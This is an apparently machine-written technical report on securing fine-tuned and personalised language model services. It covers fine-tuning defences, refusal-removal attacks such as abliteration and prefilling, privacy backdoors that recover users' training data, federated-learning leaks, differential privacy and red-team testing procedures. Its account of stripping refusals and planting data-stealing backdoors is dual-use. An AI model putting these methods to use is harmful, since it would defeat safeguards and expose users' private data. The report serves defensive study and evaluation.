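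Surgery is easier to adopt because a provider can use it with an existing base model, which makes it the more practical choice for a company that builds on somebody else's model. It took about 14 minutes per job instead of 11 and used about 5% more memory. On two further sets of malicious prompts, it reduced harmful responses from 28.8% to 9.5% and from 30.9% to 13.0%. A provider that trains its own base model and offers narrow tasks has reason to try Antibody first.

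The provider should control the training settings. With Antibody, harmful responses began to rise sharply when the learning rate, the size of each training step, was ten times the normal one. With Surgery, at ten times its own normal rate, 23.3% of responses were harmful and maths accuracy fell to 6.2%. The strength of Surgery's penalty, λ, also needs tuning for each model. Raising it from 300 to 500 made almost no difference on Llama but nearly doubled harmful responses on Qwen2.5-14B, from 11.3% to 22.2%.

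A defence that works in one test may not work in another. The Antibody and Surgery papers both tested the defence Lisa on a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Lisa cut harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.0% in the Antibody experiments but raised them from 27.3% to 32.2% in the Surgery experiments. Li and colleagues likewise found that a defence for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another phase, and that its success depends on the model and its earlier safety training. A provider therefore has to test a defence on its own model and with its own training settings before relying on it.

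### Repair, release tests and filters

After training, the provider can try to repair the tuned model. One method, Safe LoRA, keeps only the part of an adapter's update that lies in directions it classifies as safe. As a simplified example, if an update is (3, 4) and the second number represents a direction that weakens refusals, the repaired update is (3, 0). If the customer's task also needed that direction, the model loses some of what it learned. Other methods delete weights that seem responsible for harmful answers, or blend the tuned model with the original.

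Repair works regardless of the customer's training settings. It is best suited to accidental damage, because the customer then wants to keep the rest of the model. If a third party has tampered with the data, removing the bad examples and retraining from the clean base model is more reliable. If the customer uploaded harmful data on purpose, the provider can refuse to release the fine-tuned model.

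After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model for harmful responses. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes an automatic evaluation that does this before the customer can deploy the model, and OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. The most useful test compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on the same harmful requests, which is also the best way to catch accidental damage. As with a downloaded adapter, a model that passes may still contain a backdoor.

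Release tests can also reject honest customers' models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, a customer reports that a model failed after training with the same data and settings that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. Providers should record which version of the tests each model passed, so they can tell a change in the tests from a change in the model.

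The last control filters requests and answers while people use the model. The filter is a separate program, so a customer's training cannot weaken it, and it covers all three kinds of bad data. OpenAI's filter sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. For individual users, OpenAI may hold back an answer during extra checks or block the user.

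OpenAI documents this process for GPT-5 and later models, but its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only the older GPT-4.1 family for this kind of training. Customers should therefore not assume the same filter covers their tuned models. An application company can run its own filter, and one that serves children or patients should do so even if OpenAI's filter also applies.

### Defences in models that anyone can download

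Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work when an attacker has the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) re-examined two of them, TAR and SEAM. TAR uses meta-learning to simulate several steps of harmful training, measure how harmful the result is, and correct the starting weights to reduce that harm. This is MAML's procedure used for the opposite goal of finding a starting model that adapts badly to harmful data. SEAM links harmful and ordinary skills during its own training, so that teaching the model harmful answers also ruins it for everything else.

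Kuo and colleagues used two attacks that involve no training at all. *Abliteration* edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusals, and *prefilling* begins the model's answer with a few compliant words. Prefilling alone had little effect on the largest model. These are the success rates of abliteration on that model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two sets of harmful requests:

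| Safeguard | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, abliteration | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM clearly failed. TAR partly held up, but it is uncertain how well. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, the paper reports a failure rate for TAR of 33% in one table and 77% in another, though it describes the search as the same. The rates count an attack on a request as successful if any of 96 variants worked. With a single variant chosen beforehand, abliteration succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

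TAR also made the model so much less capable that few customers would choose it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 47.4% with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% with neither.

In a further experiment, Kuo and colleagues measured resistance to harmful fine-tuning itself. TAR, SEAM, Vaccine, Booster and a fifth method, RepNoise, all reduced the attack's success, TAR by the most (26 percentage points), but all five remained vulnerable to abliteration. The researchers then added their own method, ART, which trains the model against simulated abliteration. Even with TAR and ART combined, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. That 67% is far above the 26% for TAR alone in the table, so a safeguard's strength can vary greatly between experiments.

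A hosted service can protect a model's refusals much better than a developer who publishes the weights. Its customers cannot edit the weights, so they cannot use abliteration, and they can prefill an answer only if the provider lets them write the start of it. The provider also sees the training data, sets the learning rate, filters the answers and can withdraw a model. SEAM's failure therefore doesn't show that hardening is useless in a hosted service. Antibody's low rates of harmful responses are not evidence of how it would fare against someone who has the weights, and Kuo and colleagues did not test it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that somebody will remove its refusals.

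Stanford HAI's warning applies to a hosted service with weak controls. A service that screens uploads, constrains training, tests the resulting model and filters its use is considerably safer than a downloadable model, although no one has measured how much safer.

### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, one of the best-known services of this kind. According to the May 7, 2026 notice on its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access first, then inactive ones, and active customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

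OpenAI gave commercial reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which OpenAI says that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI does not mention security in either the notice or the quoted email. The change should still make deliberate abuse harder, because a stranger can no longer open an account and start training, but it does not prevent active customers from training on bad data.

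Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The shutdown will disable any copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that someone stripped of its safeguards through the service, whereas a model on someone's own computer would keep working.

Customers who want to continue have other options, with differing controls:

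| Where | What is on offer | Documented controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models, for active customers until January 6, 2027. The nano version retires on October 23, 2026 | Screening of uploads, safety checks on tuned models, penalties for misuse |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for organisations that became fine-tuning customers of these models by March 31, 2026 | Screening that fails the whole job, evaluation before deployment |
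| Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock | Managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude, according to Sawers in May 2026 | Ask the platform before uploading data |
| Downloadable models | Anything the customer's hardware can train | Only what the publisher built into the weights |

Microsoft may soon stop offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o. It promised to keep training open until at least the end of September 2026 and to keep tuned versions running until March 31, 2027. Customers should check that training is still open before they plan a new job.

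Some customers will move to downloadable models as hosted services close. They will then have to take over the provider's work, from screening the data to filtering the answers. An honest company should set aside time for this, because nobody else will notice if its harmless training data has weakened the model's refusals.

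## Keeping one user's data from the provider and from other users

Training data can leak even when it does the model no harm. Someone may recover a user's examples from the update a device sends to the server, from a stored adapter, from the personalised model's answers, or from hardware that serves several customers at once. The provider is best placed to exploit the updates and stored adapters, and other users are best placed to exploit the model's answers and the shared hardware.

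### How an update can reveal its input

In federated learning, the update that leaves a user's device can contain an exact copy of the raw data. Consider one unit in the first layer of a network. It computes w · x + b from an input x, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. When the unit is active,

gradient for w = g x, and gradient for b = g

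The server can recover x by dividing the first quantity it receives, g times x, by the second, g. For example, if x is (2, 5, 1) and g is 0.3, the server receives (0.6, 1.5, 0.3) and 0.3, and the division returns (2, 5, 1). The server doesn't need g or the label in advance, and the step size cancels out.

If a second example, (4, 1, 3), also activates the unit, with g = 0.1, the gradients add up to (1.0, 1.6, 0.6) and 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4, 1.5), a blend that matches neither input.

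Small adaptation sets are easier to attack because fewer examples activate the same units. Suppose a layer has 256 units and each example activates any given unit 10% of the time, independently. With five examples, about 84 units respond to exactly one of them, or 17 units per example. With fifty examples, only about seven units do, so most of the examples are not exposed this way. Taking several plain gradient steps does not protect an example if a unit responds to it alone each time, because every step adds another multiple of the same input. Keeping the output layer private doesn't protect the examples either, since the first layer is still shared.

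### Large batches reveal what examples have in common

A large batch hides individual examples but can expose a trait they share. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who only observe the gradients. The attacker collects similar public data with known traits, computes its gradients on the current model, and trains a classifier to predict the trait from the gradient.

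The researchers tested this attack on batches of 16 records that shared a trait that was not an input to the model. They scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 public records and gradients from several rounds, the attack scored 0.99 for gender in census records, 0.90 for gender in speech recordings and 0.92 for ethnicity in photographs of faces. With only 100 public records, it still scored 0.92 on the census data. Another attack, meant to identify which of five people had supplied a batch, scored 0.89 for faces and 0.68 for speech.

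All of these attacks worked better on larger batches. Suppose a trait shifts some part of the gradient by 1, while other differences between examples vary it with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging 16 examples reduces that deviation to 1, and averaging 64 reduces it to 0.5, so the trait becomes easier to detect. This is a realistic concern for personalised systems because one user's examples usually share a gender, an accent or an illness.

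Most of the defences in the study worked only against attackers who did not know about them. One deleted the smallest 99% of gradient entries. An attacker who trained on gradients with the same deletions still closed 78% of the gap between guessing and certainty, compared with 94% without a defence. Another defence added changes designed to fool an attacker's classifier, but an attacker who knew the method could learn their pattern and was right every time.

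The only defense that worked was adding random noise with DP-SGD, a method explained below, but it made the model less accurate. A noise level that stopped the standard attack failed when the attacker compressed the gradients differently, and stopping that version took 15 times as much noise.

### Starting models that store their users' data

An attacker who controls the starting model can plant a *privacy backdoor*, a change that makes the model memorise users' data during fine-tuning, rather than rely on a unit that happens to capture an example by chance. The backdoors described earlier change the model's behaviour instead. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built units that each capture one example and then switch off, so that later training does not overwrite it.

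Suppose such a unit has weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5, and all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Most inputs leave it inactive, but (0.8, 0.9) gives 0.2 and activates it. The attacker has arranged the later layers so that this small output causes a very large gradient. If the step size times g is 10, the weights become (−7, −8) and b becomes −11.5, so no permitted input can activate the unit again. After fine-tuning, the attacker compares these values with the originals, finds that the weights fell by (8, 9) and b fell by 10, and divides the first change by the second to recover the input (0.8, 0.9).

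The backdoor unit switches off only if the gradient has the right sign, which happens with a probability of about 1 − 1/C for C classes, or 99% for 100 classes. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text models, including nearly perfect copies of questions from a text classifier. The recovered images were grey and sometimes patchy, but recognisable. The backdoor also reduced accuracy, and the published results come from runs in which fine-tuning did not break down. Feng and Tramèr tested fine-tuning of all the weights and left LoRA for later work.

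Reading out the examples requires access to the tuned weights, which a provider has and an ordinary user usually lacks. But the model's answers can still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called *membership inference*. This is sensitive if, say, all the records come from a cancer clinic. Feng and Tramèr describe a unit that responds only to one chosen record. If fine-tuning sharply changes the model's answer to that record, the record was in the data, and an outsider can check this with queries alone. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a whole training image from a small network in this way, using fewer than 10,000 queries.

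Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), shows how tampering with image encoders and language models can make membership inference more precise. It recommends that publishers release checksums. Like the hashes described earlier, these would detect only altered copies.

### The 2026 attack on federated language models

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to language models whose users train only adapters. The attacker is the server, which hides the backdoor in the adapter it sends out. The adapter sorts incoming texts into 2,000 slots, each with its own unit that responds only to texts in that slot. Each unit's output adds the same number to every part of the model's internal signal, and the next layer subtracts the average, so the backdoor has almost no effect on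 the model's answers.

In the main tests, ten users had 800 texts each, and the server targeted one user. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. SGD takes plain gradient steps, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales them, which makes the stored copy less exact. A similarity of 1 means the recovered text has the same meaning as the original.

| Private data | Recovered, SGD | Similarity, SGD | Recovered, AdamW | Similarity, AdamW |
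|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 70.0% | 0.992 | 62.7% | 0.817 |
| Questions on encyclopaedia articles | 75.0% | 0.997 | 72.4% | 0.926 |
| Questions on medical records | 75.0% | 0.965 | 72.3% | 0.845 |
| School mathematics | 61.0% | 0.946 | 63.9% | 0.865 |

Shi and colleagues summarise their recovery rates as 59% to 79%, but their full results for four models range from 53% to 80%. Some of the recovered text was poor. With GPT-2 and AdamW, the attack recovered 65% of the mathematics problems, but their average similarity was only 0.52.

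To set the slots, the server needs sample texts that resemble the victim's. When Shi and colleagues used samples from a different dataset, the recovery rate on GPT-2 ranged from 25% to 74%.

The rates make sense if two texts in the same slot spoil each other. If 800 texts were assigned to 2,000 slots at random, about 67% would have no other text in their slot. For a user with 25 texts, the figure would be 99%. The attack should therefore work even better on the small datasets typical of personalisation.

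Encrypted aggregation did not stop the attack. The server sent the other nine users a version of the adapter that almost never activated, so the total contained little apart from the victim's update. Users' devices could detect this by comparing hashes of the adapters they receive, a low-overhead defence that nobody seems to have tested. If the server had to send everyone the same adapter, it would be sorting 8,000 texts into 2,000 slots, and only about 2% of the texts would have a slot to themselves.

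Shi and colleagues suggest checking adapters for repeated rows of weights and unusual starting values, but do not test this either. A device could also refuse any adapter that isn't plain LoRA. The part that stores the texts needs a full-sized layer because low-rank matrices lose too much detail, though the attack still worked when the rest of the model used LoRA.

### What differential privacy promises

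Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a trained model about one part of its data, whatever method they use. A training procedure M that involves randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one element, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε and δ are the standard privacy symbols, unrelated to the step sizes and updates called ε and δ earlier. A smaller ε, or *privacy budget*, gives stronger protection. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1, or at most 99.97% when ε is 8, ignoring δ, which is normally tiny. DP-SGD achieves differential privacy by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise.

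Some developers accept a large privacy budget ε because real attacks usually learn much less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr found that this is unsafe when the starting model has been tampered with. Their membership backdoor concentrates a record's whole influence on a few weights, and the measured leakage came close to the limit. They cite a production federated learning system with ε above 8 as an example of a budget that would be too loose. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues found support for large budgets against attackers who want to infer an attribute, such as a patient's gender, but their attacker did not control the model. An operator should therefore consider a loose budget only if it trusts the starting model.

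The "one element" in the definition may be one example or everything from one user, and for the same ε, the second gives much stronger protection. A guarantee of ε for one example weakens to kε for k examples. With ε = 0.5 per example, a user with 25 examples has a total ε of 12.5, which is practically no protection. Protecting single examples may be enough for a hospital if each example concerns a different patient, but it is not enough for someone who has typed the same password into ten messages, or whose messages are all in a language they would rather not reveal.

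### Differentially private meta-learning

*Differentially Private Meta-Learning* (Li, Khodak and colleagues, 2019) protects single examples in each user's data. Each user's device adapts the shared starting model twice, once in the ordinary way to produce the version the user keeps, and once with DP-SGD to produce the version it sends to the server. The server then updates the starting model much as Reptile does. Neither the server nor later users can learn much about any one example from what the device sent.

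The user's own version has no such protection. If the provider stores it or lets other people query it, that version may leak the user's examples. The guarantee also weakens each time a user takes part with the same data, so in the main experiments each user took part only once.

The experiments compared this method with adding noise to each user's whole update, which protects everything from that user. For predicting the next word, they used three budgets, each with twice the noise of the one before:

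| Data | Single examples protected, strictest to loosest budget | Whole user protected, loosest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 78%, 88% and 92% of ordinary accuracy | About 55% |
| Wikipedia | 72%, 82% and 83% | About 50% |

Both columns apply when users do not trust the server. If they do trust it, the server can add noise after averaging to protect each user's whole dataset from other users. Li, Khodak and colleagues report that earlier studies found that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

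On small images, the method protected single examples with ε below 10 and δ = 0.001. The shared starting model still helped new users score above the roughly 62% on Omniglot and 36% on mini-ImageNet they would have reached without one. When the method protected whole users instead of single examples, scores fell below those figures. These results come from small models in 2019, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of a large language model with the same ε and δ.

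The theory explains why protection costs so much with few examples. For simple models whose loss has a single minimum, the noise adds an error proportional to

d log(1/δ) / (ε² m²)

where d is the number of parameters and m the number of examples per user. A user with five examples suffers 100 times as much of this error as one with fifty. Training fewer parameters reduces it, which favours small adapters, although the proof does not cover deep networks.

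### Leaks between customers on shared hardware

When a provider attaches many customers' adapters to one base model, their private data all pass through the same machine.

One leak comes from the key-value cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the server can reuse those results and answer sooner. A user who correctly guesses the start of someone else's prompt may therefore notice a faster answer. Wu and colleagues described prompt leakage through shared caches in 2025. Assistants that put the user's profile and memory in the prompt are the most exposed. Personal adapters reduce the risk because results computed with one user's adapter are generally wrong for another's, so the server has to store them separately.

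The provider can stop this leak by sharing cached results only within an account. The server then has to process repeated text again for each account, which makes answers slower and uses more memory. The provider can avoid most of the slowdown and extra memory use by starting the prompt with its own instructions, which contain no private data. If 2,000 words of instructions come before 300 words about the user, the server can share the results for the instructions across accounts and keep only the rest separate.

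To save memory, some systems compute a shared set of weights, called a basis, from hundreds of customers' adapters, then describe each adapter by a few numbers relative to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, warn that a basis derived from private adapters may break the isolation between customers. None of their experiments recovers anyone's data from a basis, so the size of the risk is unknown.

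Their own system, SALT, avoids the problem. The provider trains a larger adapter of rank 16 for each subject area on public data and freezes it. Each customer's private data is then used to train only a tiny adapter, of rank 1 or 2, on top of it. On a test of school mathematics, SALT scored 56.9% with a private adapter of rank 1, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary private adapter of rank 16 and 49.0% for the best version of the common basis. The private adapter takes up 0.85 MB instead of 13.6 MB, so a million customers would need 0.85 TB of storage instead of 13.6 TB. The provider has to pay for the public training, and customers whose data fits none of the subject areas need an ordinary adapter.

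Even with separate weights, the server must attach the right adapter to each request. It should choose the adapter from the logged-in account, never from a name the customer supplies in the request. Encrypting each adapter with its own key limits the damage if someone copies the storage. A separate server process for each customer would give stronger isolation, but the provider would lose most of the savings from sharing a base model. This isolation is probably worth the price for a bank or a hospital, but too expensive for individual users.

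None of these measures stops the provider from seeing users' data, but trusted hardware can, at least in part. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran a base model and a private adapter inside a region of memory that the processor shields from the cloud operator. The hardware issues signed evidence of which software is running. The adapter's owner checks this evidence before releasing the decryption key, and the person sending a prompt checks it first.

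The protected service gave identical output to unprotected software in 400 dialogues and took 0.94% longer. That figure compares two programs inside the same shielded region, so it excludes any slowdown from the shielding itself or from running the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. The service had only one fixed adapter. The cloud machine's security updates were out of date, and the researchers had to relax their rules to accept it. Their protection does not cover indirect leaks through timing or other hardware effects, or what an outsider can learn from the model's answers.

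### Deleting data that has already shaped a model

Deleting a user's files does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. If the data was used to train only that user's personal adapter, the provider can delete the adapter. If the user has withdrawn only some examples, the provider can instead train a new adapter on the rest. The provider also has to delete cached results and backups. If each adapter has its own encryption key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, which is easier than finding them all.

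The shared starting model is much harder to correct. The server cannot just subtract the user's old update, because later users trained from a model that contained it. In the earlier Reptile example, one user moved the shared starting point by 0.067D. After one more round with honest users, about 0.022D of that shift remains, or a third. Subtracting the full 0.067D would leave the model wrong by 0.045D in the other direction. For an idle parameter, the whole shift would remain and subtraction would be exact, but the server can't determine which parameters were idle for everyone.

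Exact deletion therefore requires the following:

1. Return to a saved copy of the shared model from before the user's first contribution.
2. Repeat all later rounds without that user. The others must send new updates, since they computed the old ones from a model that the deleted data had influenced.
3. Retrain everyone's adapters on the new shared model, along with any global adapter.
4. Recompute any common basis, and replace any other model that learned from the old one's outputs.

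If the user joined in round 400 of 1,000, the provider has to repeat about 600 rounds, and some of the other users may have left by then. Handling a month's requests together would save work, because one rerun from the earliest affected round covers them all.

Differential privacy for whole users is an alternative to removing a user's influence after training. With a small ε, the shared model would be much the same without any one user's data, so there is little influence left to remove. Differential privacy for single examples doesn't give that assurance to a user who contributed hundreds. Before collecting the data, the provider should settle the legal question of whether a regulator would accept either form as deletion.

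Keeping private data out of the shared weights from the start takes much less work than removing it later. In a design like SALT, the provider can delete a customer's small adapter without retraining anything, because the shared weights were never trained on that customer's data.

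## Testing the deployed system and responding to an attack

Each check described so far covers one part of the service, but users use all the parts together, and each user gets a slightly different system. Testing one account, or the model without personal data, can miss a failure that affects thousands of people. The operator therefore has to test many adapted versions and plan for attacks that still succeed.

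### What existing evaluations cover

Standard tests exist mainly for fine-tuning. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent methods for preserving a model's safeguards and found that over 60% were evaluated with a combination of datasets that no other method used. Such differences make results hard to compare, including the conflicting ones for Lisa described earlier.

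The SafeTuneBed toolkit standardises these experiments. It supplies seven training datasets, each available clean or with 5% or 30% harmful examples. Defences plug into it through a common interface, and it scores every tuned model on the same tests of safety and general ability. In a demonstration on Llama-2-7B-chat, an old model, 30% harmful data raised attack success from 13% to 62% under ordinary LoRA training and from 17% to 49% with Lisa. But on clean data, Lisa was sometimes the worst of the methods compared, with attack success of up to 39%.

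SafeTuneBed counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal keyword. This measure counts nonsense as a successful attack and misses answers that apologise and then comply. The toolkit also uses a language model to rate how harmful responses are from 1 to 5, and operators should report both numbers. Its tests score one tuned model at a time, so they do not show how results vary among a service's users.

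The June 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues finds gaps in how personalised language models are evaluated. Most tests apply the same safety standard to everyone, although the same advice on a drug dose may suit a nurse but endanger a patient. Researchers also tend to test personalisation techniques separately, with fixed profiles and short conversations, so they miss harm that builds up over months.

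Some newer benchmarks take the user into account. U-SafeBench has more than 130 user profiles and 2,700 instructions. CURATe tests whether an assistant keeps important personal facts in mind over several turns, and ten leading models systematically failed. On PENGUIN, which has 14,000 scenarios, safety scores rose by 43.2% when models received information about the user. A test without profiles can thus underestimate a service's safety. These three benchmarks mainly test whether answers suit the user, but a service that relies on profiles for safety also gives attackers a reason to falsify them.

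### A test procedure for the whole service

1. Copy the service exactly as users receive it, including any compression of the model, and connect it to dummy tools and accounts.
2. Build simulated users. Draw most of them at random to match the real mix, then add more from rare groups, such as people with few examples or uncommon languages.
3. Adapt the service to each simulated user twice, once with clean data and once under attack, and keep everything else the same.
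4. Attack each access point separately. Then combine attacks that could follow one another, such as a hostile email that enters the memory and later triggers a payment.
5. Measure the results immediately, after further adaptation, and after the next update to the shared model.
6. Keep some simulated accounts running, and repeat the tests whenever a shared part changes.

Compression matters in the first step because it can activate an attack. In its taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) warns that a language model can appear harmless at full precision but become harmful once somebody stores its weights with fewer bits. Luo and colleagues describe a similar attack that stays hidden until a user removes some of the model's weights to save memory.

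Some simulated users should change jobs or preferences during the test, to cover the long-term behaviour that existing evaluations miss. Simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones, so the operator should compare some results with results from volunteers.

The attacks could be as follows:

| Access point | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | Plants a known backdoor in a test copy | The trigger works after a user's adaptation |
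| Updates and ratings | Controls a few accounts over many rounds | Other users' versions change |
| Hypernetwork | Sends hostile updates if users can train it, and hostile profiles if they cannot | Generated models misbehave |
| Adaptation examples | Alters one example, then several | The user's version gets later inputs wrong |
| Profile and memory | Puts a false statement in a file, email or web page, as MemoryDojo does with tool results | The assistant stores, retrieves and uses it (three separate scores) |
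| Third-party adapters | Loads known bad adapters, alone and combined | They pass the checks and misbehave |
| Fine-tuning access | Uploads harmless and partly harmful data | The tuned model gives more harmful answers than the base model |
| Private data | Adds a unique invented phrase to one user's data | Another account, or someone reading the updates, recovers it |

For each attack, the operator records the attack success rate and clean accuracy, using the clean copy of each simulated user as the baseline. If the clean copy produces the attacker's answer 18% of the time and the attacked copy does so 60% of the time, the attack accounts for 42 of the 60 percentage points.

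Averages can hide the users whom the service protects worst. An average attack success rate of 2% across 300 users may mean that the attack works 2% of the time on everyone, or that it always works on six people and never on the rest. The operator should also report results for the 5% of users with the worst results. The same applies to clean accuracy, since a defence may reduce it mainly for people with unusual data. NIST recommends measuring robustness and accuracy together, because a defence that improves one but worsens the other isn't clearly an improvement.

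The tester measures persistence by repeating the attack's trigger or request after the user has supplied more clean data. One low score does not show that the attack is gone, because later training can partly restore a backdoor.

### How much 300 clean results prove

This example uses assumed numbers. A service has 10 million users, and the operator tests 300 independently sampled ones without finding a failure. If a share p of all users would fail, the chance of finding none among 300 is

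(1 − p)^300

This chance is 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 100,000 people, despite the clean result. The upper limit after n clean results is roughly 3/n, so the operator would need about 30,000 of them to reduce it to 1,000 people.

Holding more conversations with the same 300 simulated users can uncover failures that the first conversations missed, but it does not add users to the sample. The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it detects failures for only half of the affected users, the limit doubles to about 2%.

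The limit is much looser for small groups. If 2% of users write in a certain language, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them, and six clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. To get the 1% limit for that group, the operator has to test 300 of its members. With simulated users, these limits apply to the simulated population, which may differ from the real one.

### False alarms among a million adapters

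A scanner can perform well in a small trial and still be impractical for a large service. In another assumed example, a service has a million adapters, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner catches 97 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It raises about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is real. At 15 minutes each, the alarms would take about 5,000 hours to investigate.

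A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the scanner. For example, it might catch 90% of the malicious adapters that the scanner flagged and wrongly flag 1% of the clean ones. The operator could also scan a narrower group, such as 10,000 adapters from new suppliers, which in this example include 60 of the malicious ones.

| Procedure | Alarms left | Real ones | Share that are real | Malicious adapters missed |
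|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all million | 20,095 | 97 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Scan all, then use the second check | 287 | 87 | 30% | 13 |
| Scan only the 10,000 | 257 | 58 | 23% | 42 |
| Scan only the 10,000, then use the second check | 54 | 52 | 96% | 48 |

Both changes make the number of alarms manageable but let more malicious adapters through. Scanning every adapter and running a second check on the flagged ones is better here if the operator has the computing power. Checking only some of the adapters suits slow tests, such as a long behavioural probe, that the operator couldn't run a million times.

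The second check is less useful if the same unusual but harmless adapters trigger false alarms in both methods. If it also flagged 30% of the first scanner's false alarms, about 6,000 would remain, and only 1.4% of all remaining alarms would be real. Two scanners that examine the same features of the weights may share false alarms in this way, so it is better to pair a weight scanner with a behavioural test.

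An operator also needs a large trial to learn a scanner's false-alarm rate. After a trial as small as the one described earlier for the weight scanner, the true rate could still be nearly 60,000 false alarms per million scans.

### Attackers who adapt to the tests

Random sampling estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use, but it can miss rare failures that an attacker can cause deliberately. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs naturally in one message in 10 million. A test in which 300 users each send 100 messages has a 0.3% chance of including the phrase, but an attacker can include it every time.

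Attackers can also submit many variants of a malicious adapter until one passes. The scanner in the example misses 3% of malicious adapters. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 variants passes is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. The operator can make repeated attempts harder by limiting submissions, withholding detailed scores and keeping some tests secret.

Operators have little reason to rely on fixed tests, because new attacks have repeatedly broken defences. NIST cites one team that broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for them, and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. An operator can apply this advice by giving a separate team full knowledge of the defences, a set budget and time to revise failed attacks. The team should report its best result and how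 much of the budget it used, since averaging in the failed attempts would make the service look safer than it is.

The team should also try crude attacks. NIST describes a study of 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple cropping, masking or blurring. A test suite with only mathematically optimised attacks might not cover such methods.

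Even a skilled team cannot prove that no attack exists. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a language model gives an unwanted behaviour any probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it. NIST still considers testing useful, because a service that resists known attacks is harder to attack, but it suggests that organisations may need other measures where the stakes are high. For a personal assistant, these include the limits on payments and other actions discussed earlier.

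### The first hours of a response

Continuous learning can spread an attack quickly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users as it talked to them. Users corrupted it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. NIST lists the incident as an early real-world case of poisoning.

The operator should first freeze meta-training and keep ratings, chats and model outputs out of any other training of the shared model. A freeze is easy to reverse, so a credible alarm justifies one before anyone confirms an attack. A freeze does not protect users from harmful behaviour already in the model. If that behaviour could cause serious harm, the operator should also disable the affected feature or switch users to a clean model without personalisation. If the attack came through memory, the assistant must stop writing and retrieving suspect entries.

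Before repairing anything, staff should save copies of the current shared model, the suspect updates or adapters, the relevant examples and memories, and the logs. Hashing each file immediately lets them show later that nobody has changed it. Only a few people should have access to this evidence, because it contains private data.

Next, the operator needs to find where the attack entered and whom it reached. NIST describes *poison forensics*, a technique that traces a poisoning attack detected in use back to the training examples responsible. The operator then looks for every account that received an affected part.

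Suppose a hostile update entered the shared model on March 3 and staff found it on March 24. Of 10 million users, 2 million adapted from the shared model during those three weeks, and the trigger appears in the logs of 4,000 accounts. The operator should investigate those 4,000 first, because they may already have suffered harm. The other exposed users also need clean versions, since the attacker could still use the trigger on them and there may be a second, undiscovered trigger.

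### Rolling back and rebuilding

The operator should restore the last shared model saved before the first hostile contribution, then run the full tests on it. A model saved just before the attack became visible may not be old enough, because some attackers work slowly over many rounds. Rolling back also discards what the shared model has since learned from honest users.

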